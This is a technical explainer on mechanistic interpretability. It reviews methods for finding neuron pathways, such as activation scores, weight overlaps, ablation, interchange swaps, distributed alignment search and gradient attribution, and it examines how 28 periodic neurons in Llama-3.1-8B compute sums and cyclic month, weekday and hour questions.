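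Multiplication need not have this effect. Averaged over all pairs with the same sum, each multiplicative neuron in the period-5 group of the constructed example follows a single frequency exactly. Gated layers could learn such neurons, but in these experiments they mostly did not. The size of the effect is also uncertain. There were five training runs of each kind, the averages varied between runs by 0.12 to 0.13, and one ordinary network scored only 0.09. The gap between the two kinds is about twice its standard error. The evidence is more convincing for layers made of four smaller sublayers, where each token uses one sublayer. The average there was 0.48 without gates and 0.16 with them, and the ungated runs hardly varied.

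If the result carries over to gated language models, sorting neurons by frequency could miss a division of labour among directions. However, the result cannot hold everywhere, because some neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, a gated model, respond periodically to numbers.

A layer that has to multiply splits the work differently. Multiplication reduces to addition when every number is a power of the same base. Modulo 5, for instance, the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 3 are $2^0$, $2^1$, $2^2$ and $2^3$, so multiplying them means adding their exponents modulo 4. This fails when the modulus is composite, because some nonzero numbers have no inverse. Modulo 15, both 4 × 3 and 14 × 3 give 12, so knowing the product and the factor 3 isn't enough to recover the other factor.

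In *Multiplication Beyond Groups*, Chen, Hasan and colleagues (2026) studied a one-layer transformer that multiplies modulo 165, which is 3 × 5 × 11. They sorted the numbers into eight classes by their greatest common divisor with 165. Within each class, multiplication behaves like addition around one or more circles. In the network's embeddings, a small set of frequencies accounted for over 94% of the spectral energy in each of the larger classes. Chen and colleagues propose that the network first computes the product's class and then runs the circular calculation for that class.

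If so, the work would be divided by case, with the class of the product determining which calculation matters. When the task is addition, by contrast, every frequency group contributes to every sum. The evidence comes from the embeddings, the attention and the answer scores, so it does not establish that each class has its own feed-forward neurons.

### One task and one answer

All the networks in this section learn a single task, and their feed-forward layers produce one answer at a time. This makes division by frequency easier than division by digit would be. Every neuron in the layer is available for the sum, and all the groups support the same answer, so a group that also carries some of another's frequency does limited harm. When the modulus is prime, no group has a result of its own to check. Swapping the frequency-12 neurons between two sums would leave some groups supporting one answer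 and the rest supporting another, but no remainder would change cleanly as it does in the constructed example.

In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) studied a slightly broader task. Their two-layer transformer adds modulo 59, but a prompt may give the numbers directly or through variables defined earlier, as in "b = 17, b + 19". In the training run they analysed, the same feed-forward layer did the addition in both cases. The attention layers looked up any variables and gave the feed-forward layer nearly identical input for matching sums. When Exoo and colleagues isolated this layer, along with the attention weights that feed it, and tested it on every pair of numbers, it gave the right answer 99.94% of the time.

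This is one calculation reused for two kinds of prompt. A language model that completes 347 + 285 needs several calculations for one prompt, and the neurons that do them must also process text without numbers. Small networks trained on ordinary multi-digit addition, which process the digits in separate streams, are closer to that case.

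## Which methods find a pathway, and what does each show?

Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 feed-forward neurons, and most of them presumably have nothing to do with sums, unlike those in the small modular addition networks. To find pathways in such a model, researchers must first identify the neurons that matter and then show that they form separate groups. Methods can use a neuron's activations, its weights, the effect of changing its activation, or gradients that estimate this effect without a separate experiment for each neuron.

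### Activations: the Fisher score and AUROC

The simplest approach is to run the model on many prompts, label each prompt by some property, and see which neurons' activations differ between labels. The Fisher score compares the variance between classes with the variance within them. If class $k$ contains $n_k$ prompts, on which the neuron's activation has mean $\mu_k$ and variance $\sigma_k^2$, and $\mu$ is the mean over all prompts, then

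$$F=\frac{\sum_k n_k(\mu_k-\mu)^2}{\sum_k n_k\,\sigma_k^2}.$$

For example, suppose a neuron's activation averages 2 when a sum is even and 0 when it is odd, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. If half the sums are even, the score is 1. If the standard deviation were 2, the score would be 0.25.

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, used this score to look for separate digit groups in Llama, OLMo and Gemma models. They labelled 1,000 additions by the subtask at one digit position, so that 157 + 431 and 237 + 361 share the units label "7 + 1". They regard scores above 1 as strong and scores between 0.1 and 1 as weak to moderate, and they tried cut-offs from 0.4 to 1.0 for including a neuron in a group. A neuron is unlikely to pass these cut-offs by chance. The sums involve no carries, so there are 55 possible pairs of units digits, and by the formula above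 a neuron that ignored the digits would score only about 0.06 on 1,000 prompts.

The choice of labels is a bigger problem, because labelling the same prompts by their remainder after division by 5 would have produced a different group of neurons. A high Fisher score shows a correlation between a neuron's activation and the label. A neuron that responds only to whether the result is even can score highly for the units digit, and so can one that responds only to the units digit of the first number and therefore computes nothing.

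For a yes-or-no feature, such as "the result ends in 2", researchers often use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the neuron's activation is higher on a random prompt with the feature than on a random prompt without it, where ties count as half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=P(a_+>a_-)+\tfrac12 P(a_+=a_-).$$

An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 means none, and 0 means perfect separation with the order reversed. AUROC depends only on the order of the activations, so a few extreme values can't dominate it.

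Like the Fisher score, AUROC depends on labels, and both can miss a gated neuron that responds to a feature with both positive and negative activations. Suppose a neuron's activation is +3 on half of the prompts with the feature, −3 on the other half, and 0 on every prompt without it. Its AUROC is 0.5 and its Fisher score is 0, even though the activation's absolute value identifies the feature perfectly. Scoring the positive and negative sides separately helps, since each side then has an AUROC of 0.75. Both scores also stay the same if we divide all of a neuron's activations by a thousand, so a neuron that writes almost nothing can still rank first.

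### Weights: what a neuron could write

Vocabulary projection multiplies a neuron's write vector by the matrix that turns the final residual stream into token scores. This gives one number per token, which estimates how much each unit of the neuron's activation would raise that token's score if no later layer changed the effect. Only the differences between these numbers matter, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Geva and colleagues used this method to rank next tokens.

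For arithmetic, plotting the projection over all the number tokens is better than reading off the top few. If a write vector favours every number ending in 2, its top tokens might be 12, 502 and 932, which look random. A clear pattern in the plot shows that the neuron can favour certain answers directly, but the lack of one doesn't rule out an effect, because later layers may process what the neuron writes before it affects the answer. The projection also leaves out the final normalisation, which rescales the stream differently for each prompt.

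If researchers already know a subspace of the residual stream that carries a result, they can measure how much of a write vector $w$ lies in it. Let $R$ be a matrix whose $k$ rows are orthonormal vectors spanning the subspace. The overlap is

$$\omega(w)=\frac{\lVert R\,w\rVert}{\lVert w\rVert}.$$

The overlap is 1 if the neuron writes entirely within the subspace and 0 if it writes at right angles to it. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) used this overlap to pick out 28 neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, with a cut-off of 0.4 that they chose by eye from the distribution of overlaps. At 0.4, 16% of the vector's squared length lies in the subspace. An overlap of 0.4 is far above chance, because a random vector in 4,096 dimensions has an overlap of only about $\sqrt{16/4096}\approx0.06$ with a 16-dimensional subspace. Applying the same formula to read vectors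 shows which inputs a neuron can detect.

A large overlap shows that a neuron could write to the subspace, but the weights don't contain the sign or size of its activation. Suppose two neurons have write vectors of length 1. Neuron A has an overlap of 0.9 and an activation of 0.1, so it writes 0.09 into the subspace. Neuron B has an overlap of 0.2 and an activation of 10, so it writes 2, yet only A would pass the cut-off. The sign matters as much as the size. Feucht and colleagues found two neurons whose write vectors were almost parallel within the addition subspace, with a cosine of 0.997. The activation of one is always negative, so the two push the stream in opposite directions, even though they look like duplicates from the weights alone.

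The overlap also does not measure which direction within the subspace a neuron writes in. Two neurons can each have an overlap of 0.9 with the subspace for the whole sum and still write at right angles to each other. Sorting neurons into pathways therefore requires a separate subspace for each result, and the sorting can be no better than the method used to find those subspaces.

### Ablation: necessary and sufficient groups

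To find out whether the model uses a group of neurons, one has to change their activations and see how the output changes. Zero ablation sets the activations to zero, and mean ablation sets them to their averages over a set of prompts. The results can differ greatly. If a neuron's activation always lies between 4.9 and 5.1, zero ablation removes a nearly constant contribution that later layers may depend on, while mean ablation removes only the small variation. A large effect from zero ablation may therefore have nothing to do with the digits of the sum. Arora and colleagues also warn that zero ablation can produce activations unlike any the model normally has.

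One problem with mean ablation is that the averages depend on the prompts. Averages over prompts containing sums can differ a lot from averages over ordinary text. Another problem is that the averages may form a combination of activations that never occurs. For example, if two neurons follow the cosine and sine of a number's position on a circle, their averages over all numbers lie at the centre of the circle, which isn't the position of any number.

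A group of neurons is necessary if the model fails without it, and sufficient if the model still works when researchers ablate the other neurons under study and leave the group's activations unchanged. If either of two groups can produce the units digit by itself, each is sufficient and neither is necessary. A group that supplies only part of the calculation can be necessary without being sufficient. Feucht and colleagues tested for both properties. Setting their 28 neurons to zero cut accuracy on addition from about 95% to 24%, while setting every other neuron in the layer to zero instead left it at 86%. The second test shows sufficiency only within that layer, because the attention layers and the other feed-forward layers still worked normally.

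Sufficiency and necessity tests both need controls. A sufficiency result should be compared with the accuracy when the entire layer is ablated, since the rest of the model may answer some questions without it. A necessity test needs random groups of the same size, because removing enough neurons of any kind will damage the answer. This matters especially for large groups, such as the digit groups in Llama-3-8B, which included about 60% of the neurons in an average layer. For small groups, random neurons may be too weak a control, because many of them are hardly active on sums. Random neurons with similar activation sizes and write-vector lengths would make a stricter control.

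Correlations should also be compared with a baseline. Baeumel and colleagues compared a units group's activations across prompts with the same units subtask. In layer 15 the average cosine was 0.84, but even random pairs of prompts averaged 0.72, with a standard deviation of 0.08.

Even with good controls, ablation gives little evidence of what a group of neurons does. Removing the units group should make the units digit wrong, but so might removing neurons that only recognise that the prompt is a sum. Researchers have to change what the group represents and predict the new answer to distinguish these cases.

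### Swaps between prompts

An interchange intervention runs the model on a source prompt, stores the activations of the chosen neurons, and inserts them into a run on a base prompt. In an example from Baeumel and colleagues, the base is 347 + 231 = 578 and the source is 261 + 512 = 773. Swapping the group of neurons for the units digit should change the base answer from 578 to 573. If it does, the group carries a units value that the rest of the model uses, not just a general signal that the answer should be a number.

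What a swap can show depends on the prompts. In this example, both sums have 7 as their tens digit, so the answer would be 573 even if the swap had also replaced the tens digit. The datasets Baeumel and colleagues used avoid this problem. The base and source share one number, the other number differs in all three digits, and there are no carries, so the two results differ at every position. For each swap, they report the probabilities of all eight ways of combining the digits of the two results. A units group passes if the probability moves to the answer with only the units digit replaced.

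A swap can succeed even if the group of swapped neurons is much larger than the pathway. If only fifty of a thousand swapped neurons carry the units digit, the other 950 don't affect the answer as long as they have nothing to do with the other digits. Shrinking the group until the effect disappears gives a better idea of the pathway's size. Swapping random groups of the same size shows how much of the effect comes from disturbing that many neurons.

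### Learning which subspace to swap

If a result lies along directions that many neurons share, no group of whole neurons will match it exactly. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, instead learns which subspace to swap. It requires a hypothesis stated as a simple algorithm with named variables. For questions such as "What is six months after August?", the variables could be the starting month, the number of months to add and the answer.

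Training leaves the model's own weights unchanged and adjusts only $R$, whose rows span the subspace. For each pair of prompts, it replaces the base vector $h_b$ by

$$h=h_b+R^{\top}(R\,h_s-R\,h_b),$$

where $h_s$ is the vector from the source prompt. This copies the part inside the subspace from the source and keeps the rest of the base vector. Gradient descent then changes $R$ so that the model gives the answer the algorithm would give after the same swap. Taking the starting month from "six months after October" and inserting it into "two months after April" should give December. The method's score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of test pairs for which this works.

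The original version learned a full rotation of the space. *RAVEL* (2024), a benchmark for methods of this kind, points out that learning only the $k$ directions of the subspace takes much less computation. For $k=16$ in Llama-3.1-8B, this means learning 65,536 numbers instead of almost 17 million.

High accuracy shows that the subspace contains enough information to control the answer in the way the hypothesis predicts. It doesn't show which neurons wrote that information, which is why Feucht and colleagues combined DAS with the overlap $\omega$. Accuracy is also weaker evidence when $k$ is large. If the subspace is the whole space, the swap copies the entire vector, which should transfer the answer without any search. Feucht and colleagues tried up to 8 dimensions for months and weekdays and up to 16 for hours and addition, and the largest subspace usually did best. A useful control would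 be to train subspaces of the same size for a variable that the layer should not contain.

DAS is usually trained for one variable at a time, but a claim about pathways involves several variables. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) points out that interchange intervention accuracy assumes that different variables correspond to disjoint sets of activations, and that real networks may violate this assumption. For example, a neuron that detects a carry and corrects both the units and the tens digit would violate it.

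### Attribution: estimating many effects at once

Testing hundreds of thousands of neurons one by one is slow, so attribution methods use gradients to estimate how much each neuron contributes to some measure $m$ of the output, such as the score of the right answer minus the score of a wrong one. The estimate that takes the least compute multiplies the gradient by the change in activation, but it fails when the effect levels off. For example, if $m=\min(a,1)$ and the activation $a$ rises from 0 to 2, $m$ rises by 1, but the estimate is zero because the gradient at $a=2$ is zero.

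Integrated gradients avoids this by averaging the gradient along the way from a reference activation $a_i'$ to the actual activation $a_i$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(a_i-a_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_i}\bigg|_{a_i'+\alpha(a_i-a_i')}d\alpha.$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 for half the way and 0 for the rest, so the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is correct. The reference can be zero or the neuron's activation on another prompt.

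If only one neuron's activation changes, the integral equals the effect of swapping that neuron alone. If all the neurons in a layer change together, their attributions add up to the total change but need not match the effects of individual swaps. For example, let $m=\min(1,a_1+a_2)$, and let both activations go from 0 to 1. Resetting only one neuron to 0 has no effect, because the other keeps $m$ at 1. Changing them together gives each an attribution of 0.5. Both figures are correct, but ranking neurons by one may select a different group than ranking them by the other.

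In practice, one approximates the integral by a finite number of steps. Arora and colleagues used ten, and they cite earlier work that found the method noisy in deep models. They preferred RelP (relevance patching), which Jafari and colleagues proposed in 2025 and which Arora and colleagues developed at the same time. RelP needs only one backward pass. It leaves the model's output unchanged but computes the gradient as if the model were nearly linear around the current input:

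- The normalisation divides by a constant.
- The attention weights are constants.
- In $\mathrm{SiLU}(g)=g\,\sigma(g)$, where $\sigma(g)=1/(1+e^{-g})$, the factor $\sigma(g)$ is a constant.
- Wherever the model multiplies two variable quantities, such as the gate and up values of a neuron, both gradients are halved.

The halving prevents double counting. Without it, the gate and up values of a gated neuron with activation $a=\mathrm{SiLU}(g)\,u$ would each receive an attribution of $a$, for a total of $2a$. With it, each receives $a/2$, so when $g=u=4$ and the activation is 15.71, each gets 7.86. But an even split can be wrong when two prompts give the neuron the same gate value and different up values. The up value then causes the entire change in activation, but RelP gives it only half the attribution.

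RelP can also estimate how strongly one neuron affects another, which helps identify what a group of neurons reads. Arora and colleagues distinguish a neuron's total effect on a later neuron, which includes routes through the feed-forward layers in between, from its direct effect, which they compute by blocking the gradient in those layers. They needed fewer connections to reproduce the model's behaviour when they used direct effects.

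### Faithfulness and completeness

A ranking of neurons gives a candidate circuit $C$, and researchers then have to check it on the real model. Let $m(C)$ be the measure when they mean-ablate everything outside the circuit, $m(\bar C)$ the measure when they mean-ablate the circuit itself, $m(M)$ the measure for the full model, and $m(\varnothing)$ the measure when they ablate all candidate units. With averages over the test prompts, the two scores are

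$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)},\qquad
\text{completeness}=\frac{m(\bar C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}.$$

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. Suppose the full model prefers the right answer by 5 points, and by 1 point with everything ablated. If the circuit alone gives 4.6 points, its faithfulness is 0.9. If the model without the circuit gives 1.4 points, its completeness is 0.1. Faithfulness thus measures sufficiency, and completeness measures how much of the behaviour remains without the circuit. (Papers on attribution also use "completeness" for the unrelated property that attributions add up to the total.)

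Because the scores use averages, errors in opposite directions can cancel. A circuit that gives 9 points on one prompt and 1 on another gets a perfect faithfulness score if the full model gives 5 on both. Neither score measures how a circuit is divided. A set of neurons that produces all three digits of a sum can be perfectly faithful and complete whether or not each digit has its own neurons. A test for pathways would have to compute the scores for each digit separately and check, for example, that removing the units group lowers the score for the units digit without changing the scores for the tens and hundreds.

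All these methods also work on the units of learned replacements for a layer, such as transcoders, but then the results depend on the replacement as well. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) found in five model families that swapping a single word for a synonym often changed which units of such replacements were most active.

### Swaps that open an unused route

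Swapping a subspace's value can change the answer exactly as predicted even though the model does not normally use that subspace. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how. Suppose a layer's activations have two coordinates. The first differs between prompts but does not affect anything downstream. The second affects the answer but is the same for both prompts. The source prompt produces $(2,0)$ and the base prompt produces $(-2,0)$. Replacing either or both of the base's coordinates with the source's leaves the answer unchanged.

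Now suppose we swap along the diagonal direction $v=(1,1)/\sqrt2$. The source has a component of $\sqrt2$ along it and the base has $-\sqrt2$, so the swap adds $2\sqrt2\,v=(2,2)$ to the base and produces $(0,2)$. The second coordinate goes from 0 to 2, a value it has in neither prompt, and the answer changes. The diagonal direction combines a coordinate that carries information the model ignores with one that can affect the answer but is normally inactive. DAS can find such directions because it is trained only to produce the right change in the answer.

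This illusion can easily arise in feed-forward layers. Llama-3.1-8B projects 14,336 activations down to 4,096 dimensions, so at least 10,240 dimensions of activation space have no effect on the layer's output. Makelov and colleagues found an example in a task where GPT-2 has to complete a sentence with the right person's name. A single direction in a feed-forward layer seemed to encode the position of the names, although earlier work had shown that this layer contributes almost nothing to the task. They also found a direction in the residual stream that passed further checks, and they argue that swaps there are less prone to the illusion. The subspaces that Feucht and colleagues learned are in the residual stream, so by this argument they are less likely to be illusory.

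The algebra suggests a way to check whether a direction in activation space is genuine. One can remove the part of the direction that the down-projection maps to zero, then swap activations along what remains. A genuine direction keeps its effect. In the example, only the second coordinate remains, and the two prompts have the same value there, so the effect disappears.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their subspaces. The dispute is partly about how to describe the same numbers. Another way to describe the example is that two diagonal directions both carry the difference between the prompts and have opposite effects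 on the answer, which normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that this description is equivalent, but find it implausible that feed-forward layers would contain so many perfectly cancelling pairs. If a model worked this way, a swap along one diagonal would reveal a real part of its mechanism.

Swapping whole neurons instead of learned directions only partly avoids the problem. Two neurons with the same activations and opposite write vectors cancel out, but swapping only one of them changes the layer's output. Swapping the whole layer too is therefore a useful check. If that has little effect on the answer, a large effect from one group within the layer is suspicious.

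### Contributions that cancel and components that compensate

An active neuron can also look unimportant because the contributions of the paths through it cancel. A path is a chain of neurons from the input to the output. In *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026) measure each path's contribution by multiplying the gradients along the chain and integrating the product between a reference input and the actual one. A neuron's contribution is the sum of the contributions of all paths through it.

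Liu and colleagues applied this to a small network that recognises handwritten digits, with three hidden layers of 128 neurons each. One neuron in the first layer was active on images of a 3 but contributed almost nothing to the score for "3". Its 16,384 onward paths through the next two layers included strong positive and negative ones that nearly cancelled. These paths were about as strong as in cases where the neuron had a large net effect. A method that gives each neuron a single number would not have shown this cancellation. The researchers chose the neuron because it was active but contributed little, so the example shows that such cancellation happens but not how common it is. The network also differs from a language model, because it classifies images and has no residual stream.

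A related problem arises in language models when other components compensate for an ablation. McGrath et al. reported this in 2023, and Makelov et al. and Liu et al. cite it as a source of false negatives. Suppose a group normally adds 3 points to the right answer's score, and when it is ablated, a later component adds 2.8 points more than usual. The ablation then lowers the score by only 0.2 points, so the group looks almost irrelevant.

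Later components can compensate for an ablated group, so a null result is weak evidence that the group does nothing. Compensation is less of a problem when ablation causes a large drop in accuracy, because that drop remains despite any compensation. One remedy is to hold the later components at their original activations during the ablation, which measures the group's direct effect. Another is to ablate the group together with its suspected backups.

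### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even a careful experiment may fit more than one explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* examines whether interpretability results are identifiable, meaning that only one explanation fits the evidence. For methods such as DAS, researchers choose an algorithm first and then look for it in the network. The paper notes that a vast number of algorithms are possible, but earlier work proposed only a few candidates by hand. It also notes that researchers usually test these candidates on a random sample of inputs because testing every combination is impractical.

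Several circuits can easily fit the same behaviour in a modular addition network. The four frequency groups in the transformer of Yip and colleagues are partly redundant, so any three might be sufficient, which would give four different circuits. Testing for completeness rules out all four, because the remaining group still favours the right answer when the three in the circuit are ablated.

However, completeness doesn't show what a group computes. A swap can distinguish between two descriptions of a group if they predict different answers. In the constructed example of 8 + 6, it does so for the period-2 neuron, which affects the last digit but carries only whether the sum is even. A swap can rule out a description that someone has thought of, but it can't show that no other description fits.

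### The methods against the four tests

No single method covers all four tests for a pathway. Researchers could make a convincing case by using activations, weights or attribution to propose the groups, then swapping each group separately to test them.

| Method | Membership | Write directions | Selective dependence | Causal independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher score, AUROC | Propose members for the chosen labels | No evidence | Correlation only | No evidence |
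| Vocabulary projection | Proposes members by the tokens they favour | Direct effects on tokens only | No evidence | No evidence |
| Overlap $\omega$ | Proposes members that can write to a known subspace | Yes, with a separate subspace for each result | Read vectors show possible inputs | No evidence |
| Zero or mean ablation | Tests whether a proposed group is necessary or sufficient | No evidence | No evidence | Partial, with a separate score for each result |
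| Interchange intervention on neurons | Tests a proposed group | No evidence | Yes, if source and base differ only in irrelevant inputs | Yes, if every digit of the two results differs |
| Distributed alignment search | Finds directions, not neurons | Supplies the subspaces for $\omega$ | Partial, for the variables in the hypothesis | For subspaces, not for groups of neurons |
| Integrated gradients, RelP | Rank neurons for one result | No evidence | Estimates of which earlier neurons drive a group | Estimates only |

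## How does Llama-3.1-8B split a sum among 28 neurons?

Llama-3.1-8B outputs the answer to 18 + 4 as a single token, and 28 neurons in layer 18 do most of that layer's share of the calculation. Feucht and colleagues found these neurons by combining learned subspaces, write-vector overlaps and ablation. The neurons form groups by period, much like those in small modular addition networks, even though Llama learned to add by predicting text and ordinary sums don't wrap around.

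### Periodic numbers in pretrained models

Earlier work had found periodic number features in language models. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, fine-tuned GPT-2-XL on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93" until it answered 99.74% of unseen ones correctly. They then converted each layer's output into scores for the number tokens. Some layers raised the scores of all numbers near the correct sum, 108, while others raised those of all numbers with the same remainder as 108 when divided by, for example, 2. Apart from long waves, the scores consisted mostly of waves with periods near 2, 2.5, 5 and 10.

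Long waves help locate a number approximately, and short waves help distinguish it from its neighbours. A wave of period 520 that peaks at 108 is only 0.00007 lower at 109, while a wave of period 2 falls from 1 to −1 over the same step. In GPT-2-XL, removing the short waves from the feed-forward layers or the long ones from the attention layers did not affect performance. Zhou and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers mainly estimate the size of the answer and attention layers mainly find its remainders.

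Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B without fine-tuning. They described each number as a point on a generalised helix, which combines a straight line with circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. In GPT-J, feed-forward layers 14 to 18 combined the helices of the two addends into a helix for the sum, and later layers turned it into an answer. GPT-J still answered 80% of prompts correctly when they kept 1% of its neurons and mean-ablated the rest, but they could not isolate how the neurons combined the two helices. The helix for the sum had a weaker causal effect in Llama, which they tentatively attributed to its gated layers.

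Periodic features are common, and it is easy to read too much into them. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (*Convergent Evolution*, 2026) found strong waves of periods 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of every pretrained system they examined, including models without attention and older word embeddings. Even a plain list of how often each number occurs in the training text has these waves. But a linear classifier could read off a number's remainder in only some of the systems.

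A simplified version of the proof shows that embeddings can have a strong wave of period 10 even when the last digit can't be read from them. Suppose the embedding of a number is its last digit plus $B$ times its number of tens. With $B=0.01$, all two-digit numbers that end in 7 have embeddings close to 7. With $B=3$, the numbers 7, 14 and 21 all have the embedding 7, so the embedding doesn't determine the last digit. The wave of period 10 is equally strong in both cases, because its strength depends only on the average embedding for each last digit.

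Fu and colleagues found that an LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, had a stronger period-10 wave than a transformer trained on the same text, but classifiers could not recover remainders from the LSTM's embeddings better than chance. With the transformer's embeddings, the classifiers scored 85 for the last digit, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. Scores for remainders after division by 3, 7 and 9 stayed near chance in these models. In transformers trained only on addition, switching to base 15 made the remainders for 3, 5 and 15 readable instead of those for 2, 5 and 10. The periods therefore seem to come from the way we write numbers.

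A model could have a wave in its embeddings without calculating with it, so Feucht and colleagues intervened on the sum itself in Llama to test whether the model uses the wave.

### Where the two inputs meet

The experiments used four tasks. Three involve cyclic concepts: months ("What month is six months after August?"), and similar questions about weekdays and hours on a 24-hour clock. The fourth is plain addition of numbers from 1 to 100. When the offset was at most one full cycle, Llama answered 82% of the month questions, 92% of the weekday questions and 97% of the hour questions correctly.

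Llama answered every month question correctly when the answer fell in the same year, such as three months after June, but only 55% of those that ran past December (including offsets of up to two years). If Llama rotated around a circle of twelve months, passing December should not make a question harder, so these errors suggest that it uses a different method.

To locate the calculation, Feucht and colleagues trained distributed alignment search, which learns a subspace to swap between prompts, at every layer and for each variable separately. The results changed at the feed-forward layer of layer 18, at the last token of the prompt. Just before this feed-forward layer, swapping the subspace for the starting month changed the answer as predicted in 93% of test pairs, and swapping the subspace for the offset did so in 97%. Just after it, the success rate for the starting month was about 80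 percentage points lower, while swapping the subspace for the output month succeeded in 85% of pairs. Swaps of the entire residual stream suggest that the offset reaches the last token at layer 15 and the starting month only at layer 18, just before the feed-forward layer combines them.

Plain addition shows the same pattern less clearly. The subspace for the sum worked in 97% of pairs, but the subspaces for the two addends worked in only 62% and 64%. Llama may have partly merged the addends before this layer, or it may store them in a form that a 16-dimensional subspace can't separate.

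### Six months after August is 14

If Llama answers month questions by ordinary addition, layer 18 should contain 6 + 8 = 14 before later layers turn this into February. To test this, Feucht and colleagues took the activations from "six months after August", restricted to the combined output subspaces of the month and addition tasks, and inserted them into unrelated additions. Llama then tended to answer 14. Over all month prompts, it gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time, and it never answered with a month.

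The swap also produced different numbers for sums that lead to the same month, such as 3 and 15, which both mean March. Even when Llama answered a month prompt wrongly, swaps from that prompt produced the right sum 63% of the time. For example, Llama could not say what month comes twenty months after October, but the swap produced 30, which is 20 + 10. Many of Llama's errors on months therefore arise after the addition, in the step from number to month.

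The opposite swap also worked. Inserting the activations from 6 + 8 into a month question tended to produce February. At layer 18, swaps from addition produced the predicted concept at least 40% of the time in all three cyclic tasks. For months, they were about as accurate as Llama without intervention.

Linear probes for the sine and cosine of the sum recovered periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 from the residual stream. All six divide 100, so 14 and 114 lie at the same point on every circle, which probably explains why Llama occasionally answers 114 instead of 14. Telling the two numbers apart takes information from outside these circles. Feucht and colleagues suggest that Llama leaves out the hundreds on cyclic tasks because the sums are always small.

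Weekdays fit less well. Swaps into addition produced numbers four too high, as if Monday were 5 instead of 1. When Feucht and colleagues steered the weekday answers by moving the activations along their probes, the results made most sense with Saturday as 0. The researchers had no good explanation for this. The two numberings may be compatible, because if Monday is 5 then Saturday is 10, and the steering changed only periods 2, 5 and 10. 0 and 10 are identical at those periods. This does not explain why later layers would treat the steered value as 10.

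### Selecting the neurons

Feucht and colleagues used the output subspaces to find the neurons. For each of the 14,336 neurons in layer 18, they calculated $\omega$, the share of the write vector's length that lies in the subspace. With a cut-off of 0.4, they found 28 neurons for addition, 26 for hours, 16 for months and 15 for weekdays. All the neurons for the cyclic tasks were among the 28 for addition, except one in the hours set.

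The cut-off of 0.4 is arbitrary but strict. Random directions would have an average overlap of about 0.06 (standard deviation about 0.01), so none of the 14,336 neurons would reach 0.4 by chance. But real write vectors are not random, and neurons that write in the directions where the residual stream varies most could overlap more with a learned subspace. A better comparison is the distribution of overlaps within the layer, where only a few neurons stand out.

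Ablation showed that these neurons matter for all four tasks. The table gives accuracy in percent. (The intact figures are within four points of those in the paper's first evaluation.)

| Task | Intact | Only the 28 active in this layer | The 28 set to zero | Signs of the 28 reversed | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 94.6 | 86.4 | 24.1 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Hours, offsets 1–24 | 93.1 | 80.6 | 50.7 | 16.3 | 4.2 |
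| Weekdays, offsets 1–7 | 91.8 | 89.8 | 40.8 | 20.4 | 14.3 |
| Months, offsets 1–12 | 81.3 | 77.8 | 36.8 | 14.6 | 8.3 |

The remaining 99.8% of the layer's neurons contribute little to these answers. But accuracy without the 28 stayed well above chance, at 51% on the hours task, so other neurons or other layers can supply part of the answer. Accuracy with the entire layer ablated would be a stricter baseline than chance for the 86% on addition.

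Reversing the neurons' signs did more damage than silencing them, because it makes the group support wrong answers instead of none. On a circle, reversing the output moves it to the opposite side, which for period 10 means a sum that is off by five.

### Six groups by period

The activation of each of the 28 neurons, averaged over all prompts with the same sum, rises and falls with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. Feucht and colleagues compared each neuron's write vector with the plane spanned by the sine and cosine probes for each period from 2 to 150. Every neuron wrote most strongly to the plane whose period matched that of its activation. For example, a neuron that responds to the sum's remainder after division by 5 writes most strongly to the period-5 plane. Most of Yip and colleagues' modular addition networks showed the same match between input and output.

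The write vectors of different groups are orthogonal, but random vectors in 4,096 dimensions are nearly orthogonal too. Stronger evidence for the groups comes from clustering the neurons by the absolute cosine between their write vectors, which recovered the same groups without using the neurons' activations.

The groups meet three of the four tests for a pathway: they share no neurons, write to separate directions and each respond to a limited part of the input. For example, a period-10 neuron responds the same way to 06:00 and 16:00. The evidence for the fourth, causal independence, is weaker because most of the interventions changed all 28 neurons or a whole subspace at once. The clearest test of a single group is an ablation of the two period-2 neurons.

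The groups also do not match the digits of the answer. The period-10 group alone could determine the units digit, and the period-2 and period-5 groups partly duplicate its information. No group corresponds to the tens digit alone. For instance, the period-20 group distinguishes 2 from 12 but not from 22, and its output also changes with the units digit.

### Split and mixed neurons

A gated neuron can use its multiplication to combine two numbers. Feucht and colleagues call a neuron split if its gate vector reads one input and its up vector reads the other. Mixed neurons read both inputs through both vectors. One of the period-5 neurons is split on the hours task. Its gate responds when the starting hour is a multiple of five, such as 15:00, and its up value responds when the offset leaves remainder 1 after division by five, such as six or eleven hours. They count 17 of the 28 neurons as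 split on this task.

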